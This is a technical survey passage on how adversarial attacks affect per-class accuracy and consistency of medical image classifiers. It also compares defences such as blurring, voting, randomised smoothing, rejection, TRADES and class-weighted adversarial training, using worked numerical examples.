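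Voting can widen the accuracy gap between classes even when the network hasn't collapsed. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, and each noisy copy of a pneumonia X-ray has a 60% chance of being diagnosed correctly, against 40% for a copy of a normal X-ray. A vote over five independent copies is right in 68% of pneumonia cases and 32% of normal ones. With 10,000 copies, the vote is practically always right for pneumonia and wrong for normal lungs, so the gap grows from 20 percentage points to nearly 100, although both classes would look extremely consistent.

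### A chest X-ray audit with class figures

In May 2026 Gabriel and Yusuf published *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, an audit that reports per-class results for an attack and tests blurring and voting as defences. They fine-tuned a DenseNet121, pretrained on natural photographs, on 200 chest X-rays each of COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal lungs. They tested it on 50 other images per class, using a one-step white-box attack with perturbation budgets of up to 0.3.

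The per-class results are for the smallest perturbation budget, ε = 0.021. Gabriel and Yusuf describe this as 2.1% of the intensity range, which would be about 5.4 grey levels. But they also standardised the images, dividing pixel values by roughly 0.225. If ε applies to the standardised values, the change is about 1.2 grey levels.

| True class (50 images each) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | 95% interval for robust accuracy | Possible consistency |
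|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 100% | 72% | 58% to 83% | 72% |
| Other pneumonia | 90% | 70% | 56% to 81% | 60% to 80% |
| Normal | 78% | 42% | 29% to 56% | 20% to 64% |

The intervals are Wilson intervals, and the last column applies the bounds derived earlier for a class with known clean and robust accuracy. COVID-19 needs no bounds because the network diagnosed all 50 images correctly before the attack, so the 36 it diagnosed correctly afterwards are the only ones that kept their diagnosis.

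For the normal images, 39 were correct before the attack and 21 after it:

1. Consistency is highest if all 21 were already correct and the 11 clean errors kept their wrong diagnosis. Then 21 + 11 = 32 of 50 images are unchanged, or 64%.
2. It is lowest if all 11 clean errors became correct. Then only 21 − 11 = 10 images were correct both times and every other diagnosis changed, which gives 20%.

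The published precision figures (89% for COVID-19, 85% for other pneumonia and 95% for normal) and the class accuracies together imply that, on the unaltered images, the network diagnosed COVID-19 56 times, other pneumonia 53 times and normal 41 times. Since it classified every COVID-19 image correctly, the two images it wrongly called normal must have been pneumonia images, and the remaining errors follow by subtraction. Of the 50 normal images, the network classified 39 as normal, 8 as pneumonia and 3 as COVID-19. After the attack, the counts were 21, 24 and 5. At most 21 + 8 + 3 = 32 of these images could have kept the same diagnosis, which is again 64%, so even the complete confusion-matrix rows don't narrow the range of 20% to 64%.

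The lower end of the range is unlikely, because this kind of attack rarely corrects a wrong diagnosis. If it never did, consistency for normal images was between 42% and 64%.

Gabriel and Yusuf stress that accuracy fell most on normal images, by 36 points, compared with 28 for COVID-19 and 20 for other pneumonia. With 50 images per class, this ranking is uncertain, because the 16-point difference between the largest and smallest fall has a standard error of at least 8.8 points. There is better evidence that normal images had the lowest accuracy after the attack, at 42%, which is 28 points below the next class.

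Most of the wrong diagnoses under attack were "other pneumonia", which accounted for 24 of the 29 errors on normal images and 13 of the 14 on COVID-19 images. Pneumonia images may have lost the least accuracy partly because the perturbations tended to push images towards that diagnosis.

All these robust accuracies are upper limits. Doubling the perturbation budget to 0.043 raised overall accuracy from 62.0% to 64.0%, a sign that the one-step attack was missing perturbations that cause misclassification.

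#### What the defences did

Gabriel and Yusuf then blurred the attacked images with a Gaussian filter (a weighted average with a width of σ = 1). Separately, they took a majority vote over five copies of each image, made with random left-right flips and shifts of up to five pixels. These are the overall accuracies at ε = 0.021:

| Condition | Overall accuracy | Images correct (of 150) |
|---|---|---|
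| No attack | 89.3% | 134 |
| Attack, no defence | 61.3% | 92 |
| Attack, blurring | 34.7% | 52 |
| Attack, voting | 72.7% | 109 |

Elsewhere the paper gives 62.0% for the undefended network under the same attack, which would be 93 images. The class figures add up to 92 (36 + 35 + 21), which matches the 61.3%.

Blurring left the network barely better than a program that gives everyone the same diagnosis, which would score 33.3%. Gabriel and Yusuf conclude that blurring destroys the textures the network needs. But they don't report the network's accuracy on blurred images without an attack, so the loss might also come from the blur and perturbation together. In the MedRDF tests, ResNet-18's accuracy on unattacked COVID-19 X-rays stayed at 94.4% after Gaussian blurring, though that blur may have been weaker.

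Class results would matter here because very different results can give the same total. With 52 correct images, accuracy could be near 35% in all three classes, or the network could have called nearly every blurred X-ray "COVID-19", giving 100% accuracy for that disease and almost zero for the others. Voting gained 17 correct images overall. If all 17 were normal X-rays, accuracy for that class rose from 42% to 76%. But the total of 109 is also possible with two classes at 100% and the third at 18%, so voting may have made one class much worse.

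According to their methods section, Gabriel and Yusuf computed accuracy and consistency for every class under each defence, but the text and table give only the overall accuracies. They also planned a third defence, adversarial fine-tuning for five gradient steps, and write that all three defences failed, but the table has no row for it. They describe no adaptive attack. The perturbations came from the undefended network, so the 72.7% accuracy under voting probably overstates how well voting works as a defence.

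### Randomised smoothing and certified accuracy

Attacks give only an upper limit on worst-case consistency. Randomised smoothing gives a lower limit by taking a vote over the classifier's predictions on noisy copies of an image and guaranteeing that no perturbation below a certain size can change the result. The noise must be Gaussian, with the same standard deviation σ for every pixel value, and the guarantee applies to the vote, not the original classifier.

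*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the intuition: a small shift of the image barely changes the cloud of noisy copies around it, so it can't change the vote much. To see how much, suppose the classifier's region for "mass" ends at a straight boundary, at distance t from the image. The noise perpendicular to that boundary has standard deviation σ, so the share of copies that stay on the "mass" side is

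p = Φ(t/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Solving for t gives t = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). If an attacker moves the image by t, it lies on the boundary and the vote is tied. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that a straight boundary is the worst case. Whatever the true shape of the region, the vote can't change within the certified radius

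R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.25 on the 0–1 pixel scale, if the classifier labels 99% of an X-ray's noisy copies "mass", the certified radius is 0.58. The radius falls to 0.21 at 80% and to zero at 50%. The true percentage can only be estimated from a sample, so the calculation uses a lower confidence limit, and the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) gives the usual sample size as 10,000 to 100,000 copies per image. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the radius is only about 3.8σ at 99.9% confidence.

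This radius measures the length of the whole perturbation, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. Most of the medical attacks described so far instead limit the change to each pixel. Changing all 150,528 values of an image by one grey level gives a length of √150,528 / 255, or 1.52, so a certified radius of 0.58 doesn't cover even this change.

#### Certified figures for one class

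The certified accuracy of a class at radius r is the share of its images that the vote diagnoses correctly with a certified radius of at least r. It is a lower bound on the class's robust accuracy. The radius is calculated without using the true diagnosis, so a wrong diagnosis can also have a large certified radius. Suppose that of 100 patients with a mass, 50 have a correct diagnosis and 12 a wrong one certified at radius 0.5. Certified accuracy at that radius is then 50%, worst-case consistency is at least 62%, and 12 patients are guaranteed to be misdiagnosed under any perturbation within the radius.

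*Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) measures each input's robustness by its certified radius. A natural next step would be to compare the radii for two diseases, listing the wrong diagnoses separately.

#### Why smoothing can erase a class

*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) shows that the vote over noisy copies of an image can heavily favour some classes. For example, a classifier's region for one disease might be a ball surrounded by "no finding". Gaussian noise in d dimensions has a typical length of σ√d. If this exceeds the ball's radius, over half of the noisy copies land outside the ball, even for an image at its centre, and the vote returns "no finding" for every patient with the disease. With two classes and a ball of radius 1, the smoothed classifier's disease region vanishes at σ = 0.651 in 3 dimensions and at σ = 0.141 in 50.

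Real regions aren't balls, but Mohapatra and colleagues prove that other regions shrink too if they are narrow enough, and they found large effects on CIFAR-10 photographs. Before smoothing, the ordinary network's class accuracies ran from 78% to 96%. The table shows the lowest and highest class accuracy of the vote on unattacked images:

| σ | Ordinary network | Network trained on noisy images |
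|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0% and 100% | 68% and 93% |
| 0.25 | 0% and 72% | 55% and 89% |
| 0.50 | 0% and 98% | 42% and 82% |

A hospital that can't retrain would be using the ordinary network. At σ = 0.50, that network had zero accuracy on more than three quarters of the classes and 98% on one. This is probably because it gives nearly every noisy photograph the same label, which would make the vote very stable but mostly wrong. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* also reports that certified accuracy falls sharply if the network was trained only on clean images. One way to address this is MedRDF's filter, which removes much of the noise before classification.

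Training with noise helps, but the gap between class accuracies still widens as σ increases. At σ = 1.00 the lowest class accuracy was 21%, for cats, and the highest was 73%. As σ rose from 0.12 to 1.00, the average certified radius of the correctly classified photographs rose from 0.34 to 1.07, so someone who looked only at that average would miss the low accuracy on cats and conclude that more noise is better.

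In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu and colleagues also tested randomised smoothing on CIFAR-10 and found the same weak classes as in their adversarially trained networks. Cats and dogs had high error rates both with and without an attack, and cars and ships had low ones. Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025) say in *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* that the certified robustness of the worst class was unexplored before their work. Their method changes the training, and they also used natural images.

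Certified accuracies for single diagnoses are hard to find in medicine. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, point out that smoothing guarantees only the label, and that a diagnosis can stay the same while its confidence changes greatly. They try to limit that change on 11 MedMNIST tasks. They group images by confidence and bound the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, for perturbations of length up to 0.1.

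For vision transformers tested on images similar to those used for the calculation, the bound held in 90% to 99% of the groups. "Certified" slightly overstates the result, because the method uses the slope at the unaltered image to estimate how fast confidence can change, and the slope may be steeper nearby. The groups also mix all the diagnoses, so badly misplaced confidence in one diagnosis could go unnoticed.

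### Rejecting suspect images

A classifier can also withhold a diagnosis and pass the image to a doctor when confidence is low, a vote is narrow or a detector flags the image as attacked. *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms* (2025) reviews such methods, including networks that learn during training which cases to reject.

Rejection makes consistency ambiguous, since a patient can now go from a diagnosis to no diagnosis. The simplest solution is to treat "rejected" as an additional outcome in the transition table. Here are invented counts for 100 patients with melanoma:

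| Before the attack | After: same diagnosis | After: different diagnosis | After: rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 36 | 4 | 50 | 90 |
| Rejected | – | 2 | 8 | 10 |

Of the 40 patients who get a diagnosis both times, 36 keep the same one, a consistency of 90%. Reporting only that figure would make the defence look excellent. Of all 100 patients, however, only 36% keep their diagnosis, and the rejection rate rises from 10% to 58%. Whether that is a good result depends on the clinic. Only 4 patients get a changed diagnosis without warning, but doctors have to read more than half of the melanoma images themselves, and an attacker who only wants to cause delay has succeeded.

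The share of a class that keeps its diagnosis is (1 − q) · C_acc, where q is the share that the classifier rejects before or after the attack and C_acc is the consistency among the rest. In the example, this is 0.40 × 0.90, or 36%. If the same defence rejects only 5% of moles and the rest also have a consistency of 90%, then 86% of mole patients keep their diagnosis, even though C_acc is the same for both classes. Studies should therefore report each class's rejection rate alongside its consistency, preferably both with and without an attack.

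An overall rejection rate is not enough, because it can hide a much higher rate for one disease. Xu and colleagues suggest that doctors recheck any X-ray for which the top diagnosis leads the second by less than a third of the votes. With ResNet-50, 7.8% of the unaltered X-rays would be rejected and sent to a doctor, and only 1.5% of the accepted diagnoses would be wrong. If all the rejected X-rays came from one disease that made up a third of the test set, about 23% of that disease's X-rays would be rejected.

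*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studies how unevenly rejection can affect different groups, though without adversarial attacks. One of its five datasets consists of chest X-rays from CheXpert, used to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). Doctors often treat effusion with a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients who have an effusion but no tube, and who may still need treatment.

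Jones and colleagues found that rejecting the least confident cases raised average accuracy on all five datasets. For the group with the lowest accuracy, results ranged from a slow improvement to a decline, and on the chest X-rays that group's accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others. They compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that makes the same numbers of correct and incorrect diagnoses but spreads its rejections evenly over the groups. The real classifiers did worse than the hypothetical ones for the group with the lowest accuracy.

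Rejecting low-confidence diagnoses can lower accuracy if a network is confident in its errors more often than in its correct diagnoses. Suppose a network correctly finds the effusion in 60 of 100 patients without a tube, with low confidence in 30 of them, and misses it in the other 40, with low confidence in only 5. Rejecting every low-confidence diagnosis leaves 30 correct and 35 wrong, so accuracy falls from 60% across all patients to 46% among the accepted cases.

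An attack can make this worse, because PGD tends to produce confident errors, which easily pass a confidence threshold. A detector could catch some of them, but its detection rate may be just as uneven across classes. If healthy and diseased patients were equally common, the 94.8% detection rate of Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska could mean that their detector caught every attack on healthy patients and missed about one in ten attacks on diseased patients.

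## Defences that retrain the classifier

Filtering, voting and rejection leave the classifier's own weaknesses in place. Retraining is meant to remove them by training the network on perturbed images. This requires the original training images and a lot of computing time, so a hospital would usually depend on the supplier to do it. Retraining is easier to test than a filter because it adds no separate part for an attacker to get around, so a white-box attack on the retrained network tests the whole defence.

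### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ to make the average loss on unaltered images small. Adversarial training makes the average worst-case loss small instead:

minimise over θ: the average over training images of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ].

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem from the first section, and a few steps of PGD solve it approximately. The outer minimisation is a normal training step on the perturbed images. Because that step changes the network, PGD has to compute new perturbations for every batch. With ten steps of PGD, training takes about ten times as much computation as usual, according to Mouton and colleagues.

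Adversarial training compares the classifier's diagnosis of the perturbed image with the true diagnosis, so it targets robust accuracy. Its formula does not include the classifier's diagnosis of the unaltered image.

### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues, who split the robust error into natural and boundary error, used that split to design a different loss called TRADES:

cross-entropy(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) ).

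Here f(x) stands for the network's list of probabilities. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one list of probabilities p is from another list q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p_k · ln(p_k / q_k).

The TRADES training loss has two terms. The first penalises wrong diagnoses of the unaltered image. The second penalises differences between the classifier's outputs for the unaltered and perturbed images, and is zero when those outputs are identical. Because the second term doesn't depend on the true diagnosis, it targets consistency. The constant β sets its weight.

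Adversarial training and TRADES differ most on images that the network misdiagnoses even without a perturbation. Suppose a patient has a pneumothorax, but the network gives the unaltered X-ray probabilities of 0.59 for no finding, 0.36 for pneumothorax and 0.05 for mass. A perturbation then swaps the first two probabilities, which makes the diagnosis correct. Adversarial training would give the perturbed copy a loss of 0.53, lower than the unaltered image's 1.02. TRADES would add a penalty for this correction. The divergence between the two outputs is (0.59 − 0.36) · ln(0.59 / 0.36), or 0.11, so the penalty with β = 5 is 0.57.

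A network could minimise the second term alone by giving every X-ray the same probabilities, but the first term prevents this. TRADES is stricter than a count of changed diagnoses, because it penalises a shift in confidence even if the diagnosis stays the same.

It is less clear whether TRADES produces more consistent networks in practice. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* reports a test on natural images in which adversarial training had an overall clean accuracy of 83.81% and a robust accuracy of 47.01%, against 82.38% and 49.52% for TRADES. Retention was therefore higher with TRADES (60% against 56%). But overall consistency could be anywhere from 47% to 63% for adversarial training and from 50% to 67% for TRADES, and these ranges mostly overlap.

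### Five medical tasks under AutoAttack

Mouton and colleagues trained networks with TRADES on five medical tasks, using β = 5 and perturbations of up to 4/255. AutoAttack at the same budget had reduced their standard networks to about 0% balanced accuracy. The retrained networks kept between 57% and 74%:

| Task | Clean balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy under AutoAttack | Possible macro-average consistency |
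|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST (bowel tissue) | 76.08% | 57.45% | 57% to 81% |
| PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays) | 83.68% | 73.85% | 74% to 90% |
| OCTMNIST (retinal scans) | 72.60% | 59.00% | 59% to 86% |
| OrganSMNIST (organs on CT) | 73.71% | 67.88% | 68% to 94% |
| BreastMNIST (ultrasound) | 74.75% | 64.79% | 65% to 90% |

The last column follows from the worst-case bounds, which hold both for a single class and for an average over classes. This assumes that AutoAttack's result is the true worst case, although a better attack might lower that result.

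Retraining reduced accuracy on unaltered images. Balanced accuracy fell by 12.5 points on PathMNIST, from 88.55% with standard training, and by 10.3 points on OCTMNIST, from 82.90%. Across all five tasks, Mouton and colleagues put the loss at 2 to 12 points.

Another of their experiments helps explain this drawback. They took training images that a standard network diagnosed correctly, perturbed each one until the network gave a randomly chosen diagnosis, and relabelled the image with that diagnosis. To a doctor, the new images would look like the originals with wrong labels. Yet a new network trained only on these images reached 59.24% balanced accuracy on the unaltered PathMNIST test images, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing gives 50%.

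The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that help predict the diagnosis, even though people can't see them. Adversarial training teaches the network to ignore these patterns because an attacker can easily change them, so the network loses the accuracy they provided. Accuracy would presumably fall most for diseases that the network recognises mainly by these patterns.

The study gives no per-class figures, so it doesn't show which diseases lost accuracy or gained robustness. On PathMNIST, for example, the model could have misclassified every attacked image from three of the nine tissue types.

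The retrained networks also performed better on images with ordinary faults on every task except PneumoniaMNIST. Averaged over the artefacts in MedMNIST-C, balanced accuracy rose from 24.89% to 45.78% on bowel tissue and from 27.72% to 60.90% on retinal scans. A clinic with uneven image quality might therefore accept the lower clean accuracy even if it isn't worried about attacks. But Mouton and colleagues didn't train any standard network on blurred or noisy images, and doing so might have given much of the same benefit with less computation.

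### Seven kinds of training on X-rays, mammograms and ultrasound

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues compared seven kinds of training, including their own, which they call robust training with data augmentation (RTDA). Some of them compare the network's output only with the true diagnosis, while others also reward agreement between different versions of an image:

| Method | Images compared with the true diagnosis | Images whose outputs should agree |
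|---|---|---|
| Standard | Unaltered | – |
| Adversarial training | Attacked | – |
| AdvL | Unaltered and attacked | – |
| DataAug | Unaltered and changed in contrast | – |
| AugMix | Unaltered | Unaltered and two altered copies |
| RobustAugMix | Unaltered | Unaltered, altered and attacked |
| RTDA | Attacked | Unaltered, altered and attacked |

"Altered" means that a program made random, non-adversarial changes. The last three methods measure agreement by averaging the three lists of probabilities and taking the mean KL divergence of the lists from that average.

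The tests covered 6,432 chest X-rays (COVID-19, pneumonia and normal), 9,173 mammograms with and without cancer, and 3,119 ultrasound frames with the same three diagnoses as the X-rays. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues trained five networks per method and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD. The perturbation budgets during training were 2 for X-rays, 0.15 for mammograms and 0.3 for ultrasound. These probably limit the length of the whole perturbation rather than the change per pixel, and the paper gives no pixel scale.

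No method was best on all three image types. On X-rays, plain adversarial training beat RTDA by 3 to 5 points at the larger budgets, and neither reduced clean accuracy. On mammograms, RTDA had the highest accuracy up to a budget of 8, but at larger budgets it fell to the level of the other methods, below 40%. Adversarial training beat standard training by no more than 5 points at most budgets, perhaps because its training budget was so small. On ultrasound, adversarial training was more robust than RTDA throughout, though both lost some clean accuracy. The ultrasound results cover only five methods because AdvL and DataAug overfitted, fitting the training images but working poorly on new ones.

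RobustAugMix and RTDA use the same agreement term and differ only in which image's prediction they compare with the true label. At the largest perturbation budget on ultrasound, RTDA kept more than 70% accuracy and RobustAugMix about 30%. Rewarding agreement was evidently not enough here, and the network also had to learn to diagnose attacked images correctly. A heavier weight on the agreement term might have narrowed the gap.

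The ultrasound frames come from only 195 videos. The paper doesn't rule out that frames from the same video were in both the training and test sets, which would make all the ultrasound accuracies too high. It reports accuracies only for each collection as a whole, not for individual diagnoses.

### Rare diagnoses

Adversarial training weights every image equally, so common diagnoses dominate the loss. The skin image dataset HAM10000 has 6,705 images of moles and 115 of dermatofibromas, a ratio of 58 to 1. Once a network has learned to resist attacks on moles, learning to resist them on dermatofibromas too might hardly reduce the average loss.

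Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, avoided the class imbalance by leaving out most of the collection. They remarked that researchers don't usually try adversarial training on such unbalanced data, and kept only moles, melanomas and benign keratoses. They used 1,099 images of each, 800 for training and 299 for testing, which included every benign keratosis image in the collection.

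The four classes they dropped include basal cell carcinoma, actinic keratosis and dermatofibroma, whose diagnosis was easiest to change in Tsai and colleagues' one-pixel attacks. Balancing all seven classes in the same way would leave 115 images per class, in total 8% of the collection, before any are set aside for testing.

Margeloiu and colleagues examined saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the diagnosis, to test whether adversarial training makes a network's reasoning easier to follow. The adversarially trained network's maps were sharper and picked out uneven colour within the lesion, a common sign of melanoma. The study illustrates how researchers have avoided class imbalance, but it doesn't report robust accuracy by class or show how imbalance affects rare diagnoses.

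An alternative to discarding images is to give more weight to images from rare classes. If each class had the same total weight, one dermatofibroma would count as much as 58 moles. The network would still have only the same few dermatofibromas to learn from, though, and might memorise them.

### Training for the weakest class

Classes can differ in robustness even when they have equal numbers of training images. In *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*, Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher (2023) adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which is balanced across classes. Under a 20-step PGD attack with a perturbation size of 8/255, average accuracy was 51%, with 74% for the best class and 23% for the worst. On CIFAR-100, the average was 28% and the worst class had 0%.

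Several methods try to close this gap by weighting the classes during training:

minimise over θ: w_1 · R_1 + w_2 · R_2 + … + w_K · R_K,

where R_k is the average worst-case loss of class k and the weights add up to one. With equal weights and equally large classes, this is ordinary adversarial training. Putting all the weight on whichever class currently has the highest loss gives the worst-class objective: minimise over θ the maximum of R_1, …, R_K. Training on one class at a time would be unstable, so the practical methods shift the weights gradually or limit how far they can move. Their published tests use natural images.

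Pethick and colleagues' method, class focused online learning (CFOL), changes how often the network trains on each class instead of weighting the loss. At each step the program draws a class at random, then an image from that class, and the loss on that image affects how often it draws the class again. In the standard setting it draws half of the images evenly from all classes, so no class disappears from training. On CIFAR-10, CFOL raised the worst class's accuracy under attack from 23.5% to 32.0%, while the average fell from 51.4% to 50.1%.

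The share of evenly drawn images controls the trade-off between average and worst-class performance. At 90%, the average was 51.1% and the worst class 27.2%. At 50%, the average was 50.1% and the worst class 30.8%, with a standard deviation of 5 points over three runs. A single training run can therefore make the method look much better or worse than it is.

#### One update rule in full

Li and Liu (2023), in *WAT*, use a rule that is easy to follow by hand. WAT stands for worst-class adversarial training. After each epoch (one pass through the training images), it measures the TRADES loss of every class on separate validation images. Writing L_k(i) for the validation loss of class k after epoch i, the weight for epoch t is

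w_k(t) = exp( η · [L_k(1) + … + L_k(t − 1)] ) / Σ_j exp( η · [L_j(1) + … + L_j(t − 1)] ).

The network's parameters then change by

θ(t) = θ(t − 1) − λ · Σ_k w_k(t) · (gradient of the training loss of class k at θ(t − 1)).

The constant λ is the usual learning rate, and η sets how quickly the weights change. Both sums start at k = 0, an extra entry for all the classes together, so the average loss always has some weight. All K + 1 weights start equal.

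Suppose a chest X-ray classifier has three equally common classes, with validation losses of 1.0 for no finding, 1.5 for pneumothorax and 2.5 for mass. The overall loss is then 1.67. With η = 0.1, and assuming for simplicity that the losses don't change, the weights develop like this:

| Entry | Loss | Start | After 10 epochs | After 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
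| Pneumothorax | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Mass | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| All classes together | 1.67 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

In real training, the loss for mass should fall as its weight grows. Because the rule adds up all past losses, the weight for mass keeps growing relative to another class's weight until its loss drops to that class's level. A rare disease would cause trouble because its validation loss might depend on a dozen images, and the rule would accumulate the sampling error from those images along with the disease's real difficulty.

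Because WAT uses the TRADES loss, a class can gain weight either because the network misdiagnoses its unaltered images or because the network's outputs for them change under attack. The weighting rule doesn't distinguish between the two. A disease that the network already misses without an attack could receive most of the weight even if those wrong diagnoses don't change under attack.

### Different budgets for different classes

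Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) argue in *DAFA* (distance-aware fair adversarial training) that a weak class should take weight mainly from the classes that resemble it. To test the effect of resemblance, they trained one network on cats and four other animals, and another on cats and four kinds of non-animals. Cats were the least robust class in the first network and the most robust in the second. Because both networks used the same cat images, the difference must come from the other classes.

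DAFA first trains the network in the normal way for 70 epochs. It then calculates p_i(j), the average probability that the network gives to class j on images of class i. For each pair of classes, the one that the network recognises less confidently takes weight from the other. If i is the harder class of the pair, the amount is

λ · p_i(j) · p_j(j),

where λ now scales the transfer. Every class begins with a weight of 1.

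Take λ = 1 and these invented averages for three chest X-ray classes:

| True class | Probability of no finding | Probability of pneumothorax | Probability of mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Mass | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The mass class gains 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32 in weight from the no-finding class and 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.07 from the pneumothorax class. The pneumothorax class gains 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16 from the no-finding class. The final weights are 1.39 for mass, 1.09 for pneumothorax and 0.52 for no finding.

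Each class's weight multiplies both its cross-entropy term in TRADES and its perturbation budget. With a normal budget of 4/255, the network would train on masses perturbed by up to 5.6/255 and healthy images perturbed by up to 2.1/255. A larger budget makes the network assign a wider region around each image to its class, which moves the decision boundary away from masses and towards healthy images.

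On CIFAR-10, DAFA raised the worst class's robust accuracy from 21.3% to 30.5%, while the average fell only from 49.8% to 49.1%. Most of the gain came from the loss weights, which raised the worst class's accuracy to 28.1% when used alone. The class-specific budgets alone raised it to 23.6%.

### The worst mix of classes

WAT and DAFA set their weights by rules that seem reasonable but don't solve a stated optimisation problem at each step. The method in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (January 2025), called CODAT, asks which mix of classes would be worst for the current network, provided that the mix isn't too far from an equal one. It measures the distance between the weights p_k and equal weights by the χ²-divergence, Σ (p_k − 1/K)² / (1/K), and limits it to η. The worst mix then has a simple formula:

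p_k = 1/K + (1/K) · √(η / Var) · (R_k − mean),

where the mean and variance are those of the class losses R_1, …, R_K. Substituting these weights into the weighted loss gives

mean + √(η · Var).

The network therefore minimises the average class loss plus a penalty for differences between the classes. With the losses of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.5 from the WAT example and η = 0.25, the weights are 0.16 for no finding, 0.29 for pneumothorax and 0.56 for mass.

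The formula allows negative weights. With η = 1, the "no finding" class would get a weight of −0.02, so training would slightly reward the network for misclassifying healthy patients. This may be one reason training often failed at large values of η, although the paper attributes the failures to an excessively cautious model.

In *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use a similar limit based on KL divergence. They argue that without a limit, the worst mix is too pessimistic to train on and often produces a network no better than one from ordinary adversarial training. They calculate the weights from the gap between the true class's probability and the highest probability among the other classes. According to them, two epochs of this training are enough to make an already robust network fairer, which would take far less computation than training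 from scratch.

CODAT and this method both calculate class weights from one batch of images at a time. A batch of 128 images drawn at random from the full skin collection would contain 1.5 dermatofibromas on average, and 23% of batches would contain none. A medical version would probably need to draw equal numbers of images from each class.

### Average and worst class side by side

The next table gives accuracies for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The first seven rows come from *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, which tested every method with AutoAttack at 8/255. The last three come from Lee and colleagues, who used a related attack, adaptive auto attack, presumably at the same budget. "Adaptive" here describes how the attack chooses its starting points. FRL is the reweighting method from *To be Robust or to be Fair*, and BAT is balance adversarial training.

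| Method | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Worst-class robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.8% | 47.0% | 18.8% |
| TRADES | 82.4% | 49.5% | 24.5% |
| FRL | 83.5% | 46.1% | 26.4% |
| BAT | 86.5% | 44.9% | 21.9% |
| CFOL | 81.4% | 43.0% | 22.1% |
| WAT | 80.1% | 46.8% | 30.9% |
| CODAT | 80.6% | 46.6% | 32.3% |
| TRADES, second test | 82.0% | 49.8% | 21.3% |
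| WAT, second test | 81.0% | 46.3% | 28.6% |
| DAFA, second test | 81.6% | 49.1% | 30.5% |

Every class-aware method achieved higher worst-class accuracy than ordinary adversarial training, but BAT and CFOL improved it less than plain TRADES did. CODAT's 1.4-point lead over WAT is too small to show which is better. Each class has 1,000 test images, so the 95% interval around 32.3% is about 3 points either way, and the result for plain TRADES differs by 3 points between the two tests.

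The choice of attack affects measured robustness even more for the worst class than for the average. In Pethick and colleagues' own tests, replacing PGD with the stronger AutoAttack cut accuracy on the worst class from 23.5% to 12.6% with ordinary adversarial training, and from 32.0% to 20.7% with CFOL. CFOL still helped, but about a third of its apparent robustness on the worst class was due to PGD being a weaker attack.

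None of these results measure consistency, but a class's worst-case consistency can't be lower than its robust accuracy. Raising the lowest per-class robust accuracy therefore also raises the minimum consistency that the test supports for every class.

### What the other classes lose

Class-aware training is usually criticised for making one class more robust at the expense of others. The table allows a rough estimate of that loss. When DAFA replaced TRADES, the average over ten classes fell by 0.75 points, a net loss of 7.5 points across the classes. The previously worst class gained at least 9.2 points, so the other nine lost at least 16.7 between them, or 1.9 each on average. The same calculation for CODAT against TRADES gives an average loss of 4.1 points each.

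How much accuracy the other classes lose depends heavily on the method. Li and Liu compared WAT with cost-sensitive learning, the weighting used by Benz and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, under AutoAttack at 8/255, TRADES had a robust accuracy of 48.6% on average and 21.7% for the worst class. Cost-sensitive learning raised worst-class accuracy to 29.2%, but each of the other classes lost at least 10.1 points on average. WAT raised it to 30.1%, and the other classes lost at least 3.8 points each.

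Greater emphasis on the weak classes also brings diminishing gains. When Li and Liu raised η from 0.05 to 0.1, the worst class gained 2.0 points and the average lost 1.0. When they raised it further to 0.5, the worst class gained only another 1.0 and the average lost another 2.1.

They also changed the weight of the weakest class by hand. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.15 improved that class's robust accuracy by 23.1% (presumably of its starting value) and lowered the average by only 0.09%. Raising it further, to 0.25, lowered both. With ten classes, an equal share is 0.10, so the weakest class started at half its equal share and some of the gain came from correcting that.

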